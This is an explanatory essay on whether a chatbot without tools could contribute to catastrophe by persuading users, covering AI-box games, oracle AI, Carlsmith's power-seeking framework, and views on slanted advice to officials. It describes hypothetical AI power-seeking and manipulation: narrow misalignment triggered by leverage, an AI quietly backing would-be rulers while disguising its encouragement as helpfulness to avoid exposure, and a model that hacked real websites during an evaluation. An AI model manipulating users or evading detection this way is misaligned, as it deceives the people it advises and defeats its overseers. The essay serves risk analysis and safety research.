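# Can an AI That Only Talks Cause a Catastrophe? Influence over Users as a Source of Power

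## What a chat-only system is and why its stakes are disputed

A chat-only AI system can affect the world only by showing text to a person. Suppose an official is writing rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and has to choose between government inspections and letting the laboratories certify themselves. The official describes both policies to a chatbot and asks which is better. The chatbot recommends self-certification, with a page of sensible-looking reasons, and the official follows its advice. The answer would have had no effect if the official had ignored it. But the laboratories will now certify themselves, and perhaps they would not have if the chatbot had recommended inspections.

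Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI have mostly worried about systems that can act on their own, for example by running code or operating computers. They disagree about whether a system that only talks also poses such risks. The answer affects how much testing and monitoring a developer should do for a chatbot.

A *tool* lets a model take an action, such as running code, sending mail or moving money, without a person carrying it out. A *permission* is a credential or authorisation that lets a model use a tool or reach a system. A *chat-only deployment* has neither, so it affects the world only through the text it shows to a person. The term describes how a model is used, and the same model may be chat-only on a ministry's help page and have a dozen tools inside a software company.

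*Catastrophe* means mass death, or a lasting loss of human control over AI or society. Even very bad policies usually fall well short of that. A *high-stakes context* is a deployment in which what the model does could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The model need not cause the catastrophe alone, so giving advice can count. *Goal coherence* is the degree to which a model's behaviour in different situations serves the same ends. A chatbot that recommends looser laboratory rules to the official, a journalist and a virologist shows more goal coherence on that subject than one whose answer depends on who is asking.

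### Borderline cases

A system with read-only web search still counts as chat-only. The model runs searches without a person, as it would use a tool, but fetching pages changes almost nothing outside the conversation. If the access lets the model do more than read, the model has a tool, even if its developer did not intend to give it one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a document that the AI developer Anthropic published in August 2026, describes an evaluation in which a model had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, with three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records later.

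Memory between chats does not change the classification either, because a stored note affects nobody until it shapes later text. But memory does affect goal coherence. A chatbot without it starts every conversation from the same fixed state, so any consistency in its aims has to come from training. Memory lets a chatbot continue an attempt at persuasion across conversations, though ordinarily only with the same user. Passing a goal to conversations with other users is harder. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists channels through which one running copy of the model might pass a goal to others: editing and pushing code, sending internal messages, and asking users to post things on social media. A chat-only system has only the last of these, and it needs a willing user.

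Code that a model writes and a user copies and runs is the hardest case to classify. The code may delete files or move money, but the deployment is still chat-only because a person has to run it, just as a person has to send a letter that a chatbot drafted. This is true even if the user never reads the code, although requiring a person to run it then provides very little protection. Once the user turns on a setting that runs the code automatically, the model has a tool and the deployment is no longer chat-only.

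### Why consistency matters only where an AI has power

The dispute grows out of an argument that chatbots are too inconsistent to carry through anything as demanding as a bid for power. A chatbot will often argue for a policy and then, on request, argue just as confidently against it. But such reversals don't rule out a bid for power, because the chatbot may be inconsistent only where consistency would have made no difference.

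The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a widely discussed case for concern in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Its premises are about capable systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. One premise is that some of these systems, after deployment, will meet inputs that lead them to seek power in unintended and very damaging ways. Carlsmith suggests a rough threshold of more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. This premise could be true even if the systems behaved well, or were merely confused, on all other inputs.

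A single model might help schoolchildren with essays, write birthday verses and administer an AI company's servers. Its behaviour across the essays and verses might serve no common goal, while on the servers it always leans towards keeping its own access and weakening anything that might remove it. The inconsistency in the essays and verses would not reduce its power, because that work gave it none. An AI needs consistent goals only in the contexts where it holds power, and it could have them there while seeming incoherent to nearly everyone who uses it.

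The risk then depends largely on which contexts give a misaligned model the chance to do harm. If only deployments with tools and permissions count, those contexts are fairly few, and the inconsistency users see in ordinary chat is little evidence about the danger. If conversation counts too, they include advice to officials, answers to engineers and possibly everyone's questions about an election. A misaligned model could then do harm in many more places, but its goals would also have to hold steady across many more places for the harm to add up. In that case, a chatbot's inconsistency is a real reason to worry less about harm that builds up across conversations.

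Anthropic distinguishes two ways a model could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers would object to. The model might consistently pursue dangerous goals across a wide range of ordinary interactions, or it might adopt a dangerous goal in a narrow subset of them and do nothing elsewhere to further or hide it. Anthropic found no evidence of the consistent kind in Claude Opus 4.6 but was less sure about the narrow kind. It was partly reassured because unusual prompts that throw a model off its normal character are somewhat unlikely to turn up exactly where the opportunities for sabotage are greatest. Mowshowitz objects that the trigger might simply be that the model has "the leverage to gain a lot from doing this", in which case narrow misalignment may be no less dangerous than the consistent kind.

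Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model goes wrong in one conversation in ten thousand, and that one conversation in ten thousand offers it real influence over something important. If the two are independent, they coincide once in a hundred million conversations, which makes twelve unrelated cases in 1.2 billion. If the prospect of influence is what makes the model go wrong, there are 120,000 cases, and they may all push toward the same outcome. Mowshowitz's point is a logical one, not evidence that any existing model behaves this way, but it does show that a model's average consistency over all its conversations is the wrong thing to measure.

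Consistency is also only one of the conditions that, according to Carlsmith, an AI must meet before seeking power would be a rational choice for it. He sets them out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and again in a later essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Some concern agency. The AI must be able to make plans, its behaviour in the case at hand must actually come from planning, it must stick to the plan it chose, and it must consider plans that involve gaining power. Others concern motivation. The AI must care about bringing about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to get the power and then use it.

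Lastly, the incentives have to favour the attempt. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and would have to spend her life on the run if she did. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught and how content she is with her job. Carlsmith writes mainly about an AI that tries to take over the world, but he means the framework to cover milder forms of power-seeking too. He counts deceiving or manipulating humans among these, so the framework also covers conversation.

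The conditions give a mixed result for the official's chatbot. Carlsmith points out that a language model may be able to produce good plans without choosing its own words for their predicted effects. The chatbot might have recommended self-certification as part of a plan, or equally because its training text happened to praise self-regulation. The laboratories get the same rules in either case, but a planner would adapt if the official hesitated, and would look for the next official to influence. The time horizon is a difficulty for the planner, since the conversation is over in minutes and any advantage to the AI from lax laboratories would be years away. The incentives are mixed too, because a single answer probably has little chance of changing a policy but also carries little risk, since a slanted answer that the official rejects looks much like an ordinary poor one.

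The framework also doesn't settle whether a chatbot meets the agency and motivation conditions, since a system could answer questions well with or without meeting them. Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet these conditions, because good assistants and good employees do, and he thinks the same traits could also arise in models that weren't trained to have them. He also thinks AIs without coherent, plan-driven behaviour could probably do a large amount of useful intellectual work.

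The disagreement is perhaps clearest in terms of Carlsmith's distinction between *motivation control*, which shapes what an AI is trying to do, and *option control*, which shapes what it is able to do. Withholding tools and permissions is a form of option control. It works very well against a model that would otherwise copy itself to another computer, but people disagree about how well it works when the person reading the model's output has tools and permissions of their own.

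### From talk to effect

A chat-only system could contribute to a catastrophe in three ways. If its answers leaned the same way across millions of conversations, they might shift an election or public support for regulating AI while hardly influencing any individual user. A single answer may also matter if the person who follows it is one of the few who make large decisions, like the official with the laboratory rules. Finally, an engineer might believe a chatbot's wrong account of a bug or a test result and build something important on it.

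At least one developer plans for the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe by influencing decision-makers. Anthropic examines eight pathways to catastrophe, including "decision sabotage" in major governments, where a model shapes the information and ideas that reach important officials to serve its own interests. Anthropic thinks this would take careful choices about what to show people across many interactions, so it treats the apparent absence of consistent bad goals as strong protection. It also admits that its ability to monitor government use is weak. The pathway is not limited to chat-only models, but little in it depends on tools.

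None of the routes requires the model to have a goal. A *systematic bias*, meaning a lean in the same direction across many conversations, whether planned or not, would be enough for the route through numbers, and an honest mistake would be enough in the engineer's case. Anthropic's February 2026 threat model included innocent mistakes in especially high-stakes situations, but according to Mowshowitz, the August version leaves them out.

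OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in late September in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. Some of them now use agents with tools, so the total is an upper limit on OpenAI's chat-only audience. People also come to rely on ChatGPT for more over time. In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI sampled one in a thousand recent accounts and found that, six months after signing up, users sent 50 per cent more messages a day and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. More than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, so a developer who checked for slanted answers only in English would miss most of the audience.

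People commonly use chatbots to look things up, including information about elections. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users search for information with them, according to a 2026 Pew Research Center survey that McQue (2026) cites in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, OpenAI describes ChatGPT to advertisers as a place "where decisions take shape" and reports that advertising there reached an annual rate of $1 billion in under 200 days. This sales pitch doesn't measure ChatGPT's influence over users, but tens of thousands of advertisers evidently find it plausible enough to pay for ads.

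People who have thought about systems like the official's chatbot tend to hold one of three views. The first is that words alone give an AI dangerous power, because a persuasive enough adviser can get people to use the tools and permissions they already have on its behalf. The second is that conversation can't cause a catastrophe, because it influences people too weakly and leaves them too free to check what they're told and refuse. The third, intermediate view is that the stakes depend on who uses the chatbot, so the same system may be low-stakes in a classroom and high-stakes when the official uses it.

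## The view that words alone give an AI dangerous power

People who hold this view start from how large organisations work. A president does not personally move troops or freeze bank accounts. The president says or signs something, and thousands of other people act on it. An AI that can only produce words therefore still has the means by which people normally exercise power. The argument goes roughly like this:

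1. Human institutions act on words. Governments, armies, companies and laboratories do most of what they do because somebody told, advised or convinced somebody else.
2. An AI could become better at choosing words than any person. It could predict more accurately what a particular listener will do after reading a particular text.
3. People who act on an AI's words can serve as its hands, because they have the tools and permissions that it lacks.
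4. So an AI that can only talk could bring about anything that people can bring about, including a catastrophe.

The conclusion could be false even if the first three premises are true. The best persuader in history might be unable to talk a general into starting a nuclear war. The conclusion also depends on whether some listeners can be persuaded to do something that drastic, and whether the AI can reach them.

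Three versions of the claim fill this gap differently. In the strong version, an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything. In the modest version, the AI needs only a small advantage over human persuaders, provided it uses that advantage on the heads of AI companies or states. In the slow version, nobody takes over, but the AI gradually changes what the public values and how people argue.

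### The AI-box games

The best-known illustration of the idea is a game from 2002. People discussing future AI often suggested sealing it inside a computer, with a single text channel to its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, would answer that an AI much smarter than humans would persuade someone to let it out. People usually replied that the person at the keyboard could always say no. Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the AI himself. A volunteer "gatekeeper" would talk to him in a private chat for at least two hours and receive $10 if they didn't release him.

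Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, and David McFadzean did so in July for $20. Yudkowsky won both games, as he reports in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*. He then played three more against people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

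After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a fuller set of rules. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately decides to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count. The AI player decides what happens inside the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both must treat the cure as real. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including by being illogical, but has to keep talking until the time is up. One gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI and can't consult friends.

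The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading a transcript and deciding that they would never have fallen for it. He has hinted only that there was no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. If his chance of winning was the same in every game, three wins in five would be compatible with any chance from about 15 to 95 per cent. It probably wasn't the same, since both losses came in the games with serious money at stake. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that they had played out of interest in the methods and hadn't cared about the stakes, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. Other people have tried the game since, and one reported three wins and three losses as the AI.

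It is also hard to say how well the game represents a real case. A real gatekeeper would know that a mistake could be disastrous, and would presumably be more careful than someone risking $10. But a real AI might offer a cure for cancer that worked, which is more tempting than an imaginary one. Since the transcripts are secret, nobody else can check whether Yudkowsky's arguments would have worked outside a game, or confirm his statement that he didn't bribe anyone or otherwise break the spirit of the rules.

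The games do count against the popular argument that if people can't imagine anything that would persuade them, nothing could. At least two people who had predicted that nothing would persuade them were persuaded within an evening by a human opponent. Yudkowsky argues that failing to think of a convincing argument is only weak evidence that none exists.

But the rules leave out most of what protects real institutions. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI has to convince a committee, but said he didn't have time to run it. A committee would be harder to persuade than one person, though perhaps not by as much as its size suggests, since an AI that can talk to the members separately might play them off against each other.

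### Oracles and superpowers

Philosophers took up the same question under the name of *oracle AI*. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This is almost the same as a chat-only deployment, except that they had a superhuman system in mind. They examine ways of controlling an oracle and find considerable difficulties even with this narrow kind of AI.

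In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) lists three dangers: traps, social engineering and dependence. Social engineering means deceiving people into breaking security rules, for example by posing as a colleague who has forgotten a password. Dependence is dangerous even if the oracle has no skill at persuasion. A ministry that has consulted an oracle on every decision for ten years and let its own experts go will probably follow the next answer too.

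Even so, Armstrong considers oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. A general AI can talk as well as act, so taking away its tools only removes options. People who think that words are dangerous can accept this, because they only claim that too much danger remains. They might add that the comparison assumes equal caution with both. If developers test a chatbot less or officials trust it more because it has no tools, some of the safety gained by removing the tools is lost.

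The most influential version of this idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, developing technology and making money. Bostrom defines a superpower relative to other agents, so an AI has the social manipulation superpower only if it is much better at manipulation than the people and other AIs it deals with. It could lose that superpower if those people got good AI advisers.

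For an AI that can only talk, most of this list depends on social manipulation. It can design a new weapon or a profitable company, but somebody else has to build it. Bostrom also points out that an AI with one strong skill could use it to acquire others, as when an AI that is good at AI research gives itself social skills. A chat-only system would have to start with social skills and persuade human researchers to improve it.

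The book's overall argument, however, also relies on physical means. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of that argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, includes the premise that a superintelligence would have the physical means, as well as the intelligence, to take control of people and everything else on the planet. A chat-only system starts with no physical means, so Bostrom's conclusion applies to it only if it can first get them from people.

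### Persuasion in Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also counts persuasion as a source of power. The report is about AIs that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world. Its examples of these tasks include "social persuasion/manipulation", along with hacking, engineering, scientific research and strategy, and an AI doesn't need to be superhuman at all of them. Carlsmith says that a system that can only answer questions may count as an agent if it chooses its answers for their effects.

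Carlsmith discusses human labour and social influence as ways an AI might gain power. An AI could get people to work for it through payment, promises, persuasion or threats. It could also influence political debate, lobbying or the direction of research, and strengthen particular politicians, companies or terrorists. A chat-only AI can attempt all of these, although it has no money of its own to pay people.

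An analogy elsewhere in the report suggests that an AI might not need to manipulate anyone to gain power. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees to be cleverer than humans and keep them shut in a laboratory. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and work out how to win a senate race. They don't care about being helpful, but will do the work for food and entertainment. Carlsmith thinks people would find it increasingly hard not to use them in ways that gave them real influence, because candidates who refused their help would lose to candidates who accepted it. This makes premise 3 more plausible, because an adviser like this gains power by giving good advice, which it is sensible to follow.

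Carlsmith is much more cautious about whether attempts to gain power would succeed. An AI that is better than the best individual human may still be worse than a large group of humans with good technology, including other AIs that work properly. He also expects automated factories and weapons to be much easier for an AI to control than ones that need human workers, which counts against words as a route to power. And he can imagine humans containing AIs that have manipulated people on a large scale and caused harm. Carlsmith's report therefore supports the claim that persuasion is one of the abilities that make an AI worth worrying about, but not that persuasion would be enough to gain power.

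### Talking anyone into anything

Persuasive ability comes in degrees. An AI might be about as persuasive as a good car salesman, or as the founder of a religion. It might also surpass any human precedent and get people to act against their deepest commitments. At the extreme, its words could make listeners do anything they are physically capable of. In its strong form, the claim is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would come close to that extreme.

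This version depends almost entirely on premise 2, and it treats the listener as something like a computer with a security flaw. Yudkowsky's slogan is "Humans are not secure systems". Research on AI models provides some support. A person who knows a model's internal numbers can often construct a harmless-looking input that makes the model produce a chosen output. If human brains have similar weaknesses, some sequences of words may be able to make a person do something wildly out of character.

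An AI doesn't have a person's internal numbers, so it can't copy the listener and try a thousand openings to see which one works. It can only read what the person types and type back. Intelligence can't always make up for such limits. Even the strongest chess program will lose to an ordinary club player if it starts with enough pieces missing. There must be a similar limit for words, because no mind could talk someone into treason with a one-letter message. Nobody knows how much text would be enough, or whether any amount would be.

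Hypnosis is perhaps the closest humans have come to the power that the strong version of this view describes. It seems to work only on willing, suggestible people, and it doesn't seem to make them harm themselves or others. People talking to an AI also normally know that it is an AI, and they can end the conversation.

A defender can reply that the AI could get around this by learning from millions of conversations which approaches tend to work on which kinds of people. It could also build a model of one listener over months and test its arguments on that model before using them. And it talks to so many people that a rare success may be enough.

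The last of these points is a good one, but it drops the strong version's claim that the AI could persuade almost anyone. The others are reasons to think an AI could become far more persuasive than any human, which is some way short of being able to get whatever it wants. The strong version depends on a guess about the limits of the human mind. Neither history nor the AI-box games come near to testing that guess, which also makes the strong version hard to refute.

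### A small edge over the right people

The modest version of this view requires only slightly superhuman persuasion. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay posted online, proposes that an AI could pick one or more ambitious people and help them take over a country. The essay argues that this must be possible because people have done it without an AI's help. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all started with little power. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever they wanted, and Stalin got the atomic bomb that way.

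The argument depends mostly on Premise 1. If one person's orders can direct a whole state, an AI that can direct that person does not need to persuade the rest of the population. That person only has to be willing to take good advice and either ambitious or fond of the AI.

In the essay, an AI's first targets are the heads of AI companies. They got where they are partly by expecting AI to turn out well, and like most people, they tend to think well of things they helped make. They also control models that write software used almost everywhere, so a company whose head served an AI's aims could ship spyware to its customers and use its chatbots to influence a very large number of users. As evidence that people are vulnerable, the essay cites users who have already upended their lives for a chatbot, though these users are probably not typical of chief executives.

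The essay also reports the objection that there is something like an efficient market for power. An efficient financial market has no easy profits, because other traders have already taken them. Similarly, any power that somebody could talk their way into would already belong to someone. Societies also push back when they notice something strange, whereas a hacker can suddenly take control of a computer that was running normally.

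The essay replies that this market fails in a crisis. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait for a crisis. It could back many candidates and concentrate on those who make progress, so it would not depend on any one of them being lucky.

Backing many candidates also raises the risk of exposure, which the essay doesn't address. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI encourages 1,000 people, each of whom has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over a country. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. But if each also has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing what the AI is doing, and one exposure is enough for its developer to shut it down, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If the risk of exposure were 1 in 10,000 per person, the chance that nobody exposes it would be about 90 per cent. The plan therefore depends on the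 AI's encouragement looking like ordinary helpfulness, which is possible.

The historical examples are also weaker than they look. Lenin and Napoleon gave orders themselves, whereas the AI in the essay's scenario advises a ruler, who can stop listening once in power. Rasputin may be a closer comparison. He had great influence over the last Russian tsar and tsarina without holding any office, largely because they believed he could heal their sick son. Others at court saw his influence, and some of them murdered him. An AI would be harder to get rid of if the ruler depended on it to run the state, but then its power would come more from that dependence than from slightly superhuman persuasion.

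Readers of the essay also questioned whether even a slight advantage will come soon. Humans have always persuaded each other and resisted persuasion, and success at this probably helped them have children. Nothing similar is true of mathematics, so we might expect AIs to surpass people at mathematics well before they do at persuasion. This argument about timing seems plausible, but it doesn't show that human persuaders are near the limit of what is possible.

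On balance, the modest version is more credible than the strong one because every step in it resembles something that has happened. It is also much narrower, since nearly all the worry it justifies is about what an AI says to a few thousand people.

### Changing values without a takeover

The slow version concerns those other conversations. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, describes several kinds of software that could make persuasion more effective. Some would analyse audiences and tailor messages to them, and some would choose what news people see. Chatbots would talk to people directly, while "coaches" would tell a human persuader what to say. Kokotajlo expected political and religious movements to use such tools to win new followers and keep existing ones.

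He expected the tools to improve gradually, not to be overwhelmingly powerful. He thought defences would improve too, and that society's ability to work out what is true would decline moderately. He argued that small advantages matter. If an idea spreads 10 per cent more at each retelling, it will reach about 2.6 times as many people after ten rounds and about 117 times as many after fifty, all else being equal. In practice rival ideas get the same tools, so such an advantage may not last.

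The essay's full title raises the possibility of "AI takeover without AGI or agency", where AGI means an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A reader asked why this counted as a takeover when the tools seemed to shift power between groups of humans. Kokotajlo agreed that this part of the title had been a mistake, but still thought the term could fit some odd cases. In one, people jokingly use a persuasion tool to make themselves want as many paperclips as possible, and it works so well that they keep using it. He called this case very unrealistic, but thought plenty of people would use such tools to strengthen beliefs they already held.

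In Kokotajlo's scenario, catastrophe would come only indirectly, because a society that reasons badly is more likely to stumble into a war or ignore warnings about dangerous AI. He gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the work of getting AIs to pursue the aims their developers intend. The AI's own goals play no part in the scenario, since human movements choose what the tools promote.

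*Partial value takeover without world takeover* describes how words alone could give power to an AI that has unusual values but isn't powerful enough to seize control. If the AI talks to billions of people every day, it could promote its values straight away, by taking them for granted or by hinting that successful people share them. Its alternative is to hide its aims and wait for a chance to seize control, which may never come. The essay's example is an AI that likes to see red vertical stripes near the letter X. It might design a logo with stripes and an X for some popular cause, or invent a slang word for the combination. Influencing 1 per cent of the world might be worth about 1 per cent as much to the AI as controlling all of it, and would be far easier.

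This version hardly needs premise 2, because an AI with so large an audience can have great influence even if it is only ordinarily persuasive. It assumes only that people pick up some of their values from conversation, as they always have. Experiments are needed to measure how much a conversation with an AI influences people.

The main objection is that an AI promoting strange values has to compete with everyone who promotes values people like better, and it will usually lose. One reply is that what people find attractive depends partly on who talks to them and how often. No preacher or newspaper has ever talked individually with a billion people, so past competition between ideas may be a poor guide to how an AI would fare.

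It is less clear that the outcome would be a catastrophe. The essay leaves open whether it would even be bad, since people who enjoy communicating lose nothing if their symbols also please an AI. A reader suggested that it depends on how much the AI wants. People could satisfy an AI that is content with a few stripes and still have room for everything else they care about, but not if it wants everybody to spend their lives painting them.

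An AI of the second kind would also be easier to notice, and its developer could retrain it. The worst case is a change too gradual for anyone to object to as it happens. Afterwards, people might not want to reverse it, because they would judge it by their new values.

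## The view that influence through conversation is too weak to cause catastrophe

People who doubt that talk gives an AI dangerous power can accept that AI is persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems changed people's minds more than professional canvassers and champion debaters did, largely because they could produce more information faster. But the sceptics argue that a catastrophe takes much more than winning an argument. Someone has to be paying attention, and the AI may have to change an opinion that this person has held for years. The person then has to act on the new opinion, often with colleagues who never spoke to the AI, while other people argue the opposite. If any of these steps fails, they think the AI will do little harm.

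### Attention and settled opinions

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a political campaign would pay $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating a chatbot's words costs almost nothing, so most of that money presumably goes on getting voters into the conversation.

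Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects outside the laboratory and finds hardly any. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the volunteers have agreed to read long messages, probably don't hold the views in question very strongly, and trust the AI by default. A canvasser, by contrast, has to interest people before they close the door. Tadepalli sees little sign that AI campaigning moved votes in the 2026 US midterm elections. He also points to OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying, and none of the five operations in the report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

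That report is about two years old, so the models behind those posts were much weaker than current ones. But Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about recent models, with less confidence, in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking.

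Nearly all of Tadepalli's evidence is about unsolicited messages, such as adverts, campaign texts and posts by fake accounts. A chatbot's users start the conversation themselves. The official with the laboratory rules also asked for a recommendation and read a page of reasons, so "easy-mode persuasion" describes that conversation rather well. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users already has the attention that a campaign has to buy, but only for the subjects they bring up. A user who asks for help with a recipe, for example, hasn't agreed to hear about laboratory inspections.

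Settled opinions protect people better, but only on subjects where they have them. Most voters know what they think about abortion, but few people have a firm view on how to certify a virology laboratory, and an official who asks a chatbot about it has probably not decided yet. Simon's and Tadepalli's arguments therefore give strong reasons to doubt that a chatbot could swing an election on a familiar issue, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it could tip an obscure decision.

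### Rival sources, distrust and committees

Someone the AI has persuaded may hear the other side the next day. The official can ask a colleague, read a report by the inspectors' union or put the same question to another company's chatbot. In a public dispute both sides can use AI, so much of the advantage it gives may cancel out. Rival sources limit the AI's influence only if they are independent. Two chatbots trained on much the same text may share a bias, and the official would then mistake their agreement for confirmation.

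The way AI persuades may also limit what it can persuade people of. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who considers the success of fact-based persuasion "good news for human reasonableness". If people change their minds because of facts, an AI should find it easier to persuade them of true conclusions, which more of the facts support. But an AI that makes claims faster than anyone can check them can also include false ones, or select only the true ones that support its case.

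Sceptics also expect people to stop trusting an adviser once they notice that it is biased. When Stafford and a reader discussed this effect, one expected trust in an unreliable model to fall a lot and the other thought it might not, but they agreed that they had no way to estimate it. The effect also depends on someone noticing the bias. Each user sees only their own conversations, and a slight bias may show up only when somebody compares thousands of conversations.

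Institutions can also limit a chatbot's influence, because most large decisions need several people's agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a 30 per cent chance of persuading each of five officials, who decide independently and must all agree. Its chance of persuading all five is about 1 in 400. But if four of the officials simply sign what the fifth has drafted, the chance rises to 30 per cent. It would also be much higher than 1 in 400 if all five asked the same chatbot and found the same reasons convincing. Committees are a strong protection when their members think for themselves, but members have less time to do so on technical questions.

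### People with AI advisers against AIs with plans

If an AI tried to gain power, its opponents would have AI as well. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage.

Barak and Edelman's argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. Designing a bridge or writing a program to a specification is a short-term goal, because people can judge the result on its own merits. A goal is long-term if it needs planning on the scale of taking over the world, with many people involved over a long time. Barak and Edelman think humans would lose control only if a powerful AI had long-term goals and AIs without such goals were much less useful in several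 key fields. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument and dispute the second.

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that intelligence helps less with predictions further into the future. The best weather models are much better than simple rules of thumb at forecasting a few days ahead, but almost no better a few months ahead. Barak and Edelman suspect that business and politics are similar. They cite a study of Swedish men tested on entering the army, in which future heads of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary) and future doctors about 1.2. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they argue, company heads should come from the top 0.1 per cent, about 3 standard deviations above the mean. However, all of these men were within the normal human range, so one can infer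 little from their scores about a mind far outside it.

The part of the essay most relevant to chat-only systems compares an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser has to explain how each proposal would improve something measurable, such as market share, and a human then decides. The chief executive's strategy might have no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because there is a good answer to every reply. People would have to follow it blindly for years, and Barak and Edelman think sensible boards would refuse.

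Some people who hold this view also doubt that great intelligence brings great powers of manipulation. They argue that intelligence helps little when trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. The dog example is weaker than it looks because an official, unlike a dog, can follow an argument.

A reader objected that an AI would need only one long-range plan that worked, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that there are none. That seems too demanding, since the AI would also have to know in advance which plan would work, and they argue that nobody can. A commenter on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* raised a more serious problem. An AI with a long-term goal might do well at its short-term training tasks so that training wouldn't change that goal. People might then mistake it for an adviser with only short-term goals.

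The laboratory case is also a problem for the idea that people can check an adviser's proposals one at a time. The official can confirm that self-certification would save money this year, but it might also slightly raise the risk of a leak over the next twenty years, which quarterly figures wouldn't show. A slanted adviser can recommend one of two respectable options and give a true, measurable reason for it, so it doesn't need a brilliant strategy that nobody understands.

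### The case for "tool AI"

Other sceptics see advice without action as a safety measure. Holden Karnofsky proposed this in 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was reviewing an organisation that worked on AI risk. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, uses Google Maps as his example. It compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. An "agent", in his terms, works out which action would do best by some measure and then carries it out. A "tool" works out the same thing but only displays the result, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought that even an extremely capable AI would be "far more safe" in tool mode. (His AI is itself the tool, and needs no tools of its own.)

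Tool AI would be safe both because a person makes the final decision and because the software has no aim it could further by misleading that person. Karnofsky relies heavily on the second reason. He distinguishes tool AI from a boxed oracle with its own goals, and he doesn't claim that the box would make such an oracle safe. A chat-only deployment guarantees only that a person carries out the action. If the model chooses its words for their effects, as Carlsmith thinks a question-answering system could, it is an agent whose only possible action is talking. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports trusting a chatbot only to the extent that there is reason to think it has no aim it could further by misleading its users.

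Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people won't be satisfied with tools for long. If human review takes half the time of every trading decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of trading, and a firm that drops the review will win. In chess, teams of a human and a computer used to beat computers alone. As the programs improved, the humans contributed less, until they were losing games by clicking on the wrong square. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to look at and which experiments to run will learn faster. And an agent can always choose only to talk, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

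Most of this is a prediction that developers will replace chat-only systems, which doesn't show whether those systems are dangerous. If anything, it supports the sceptics, since an AI that has to wait for people has less power.

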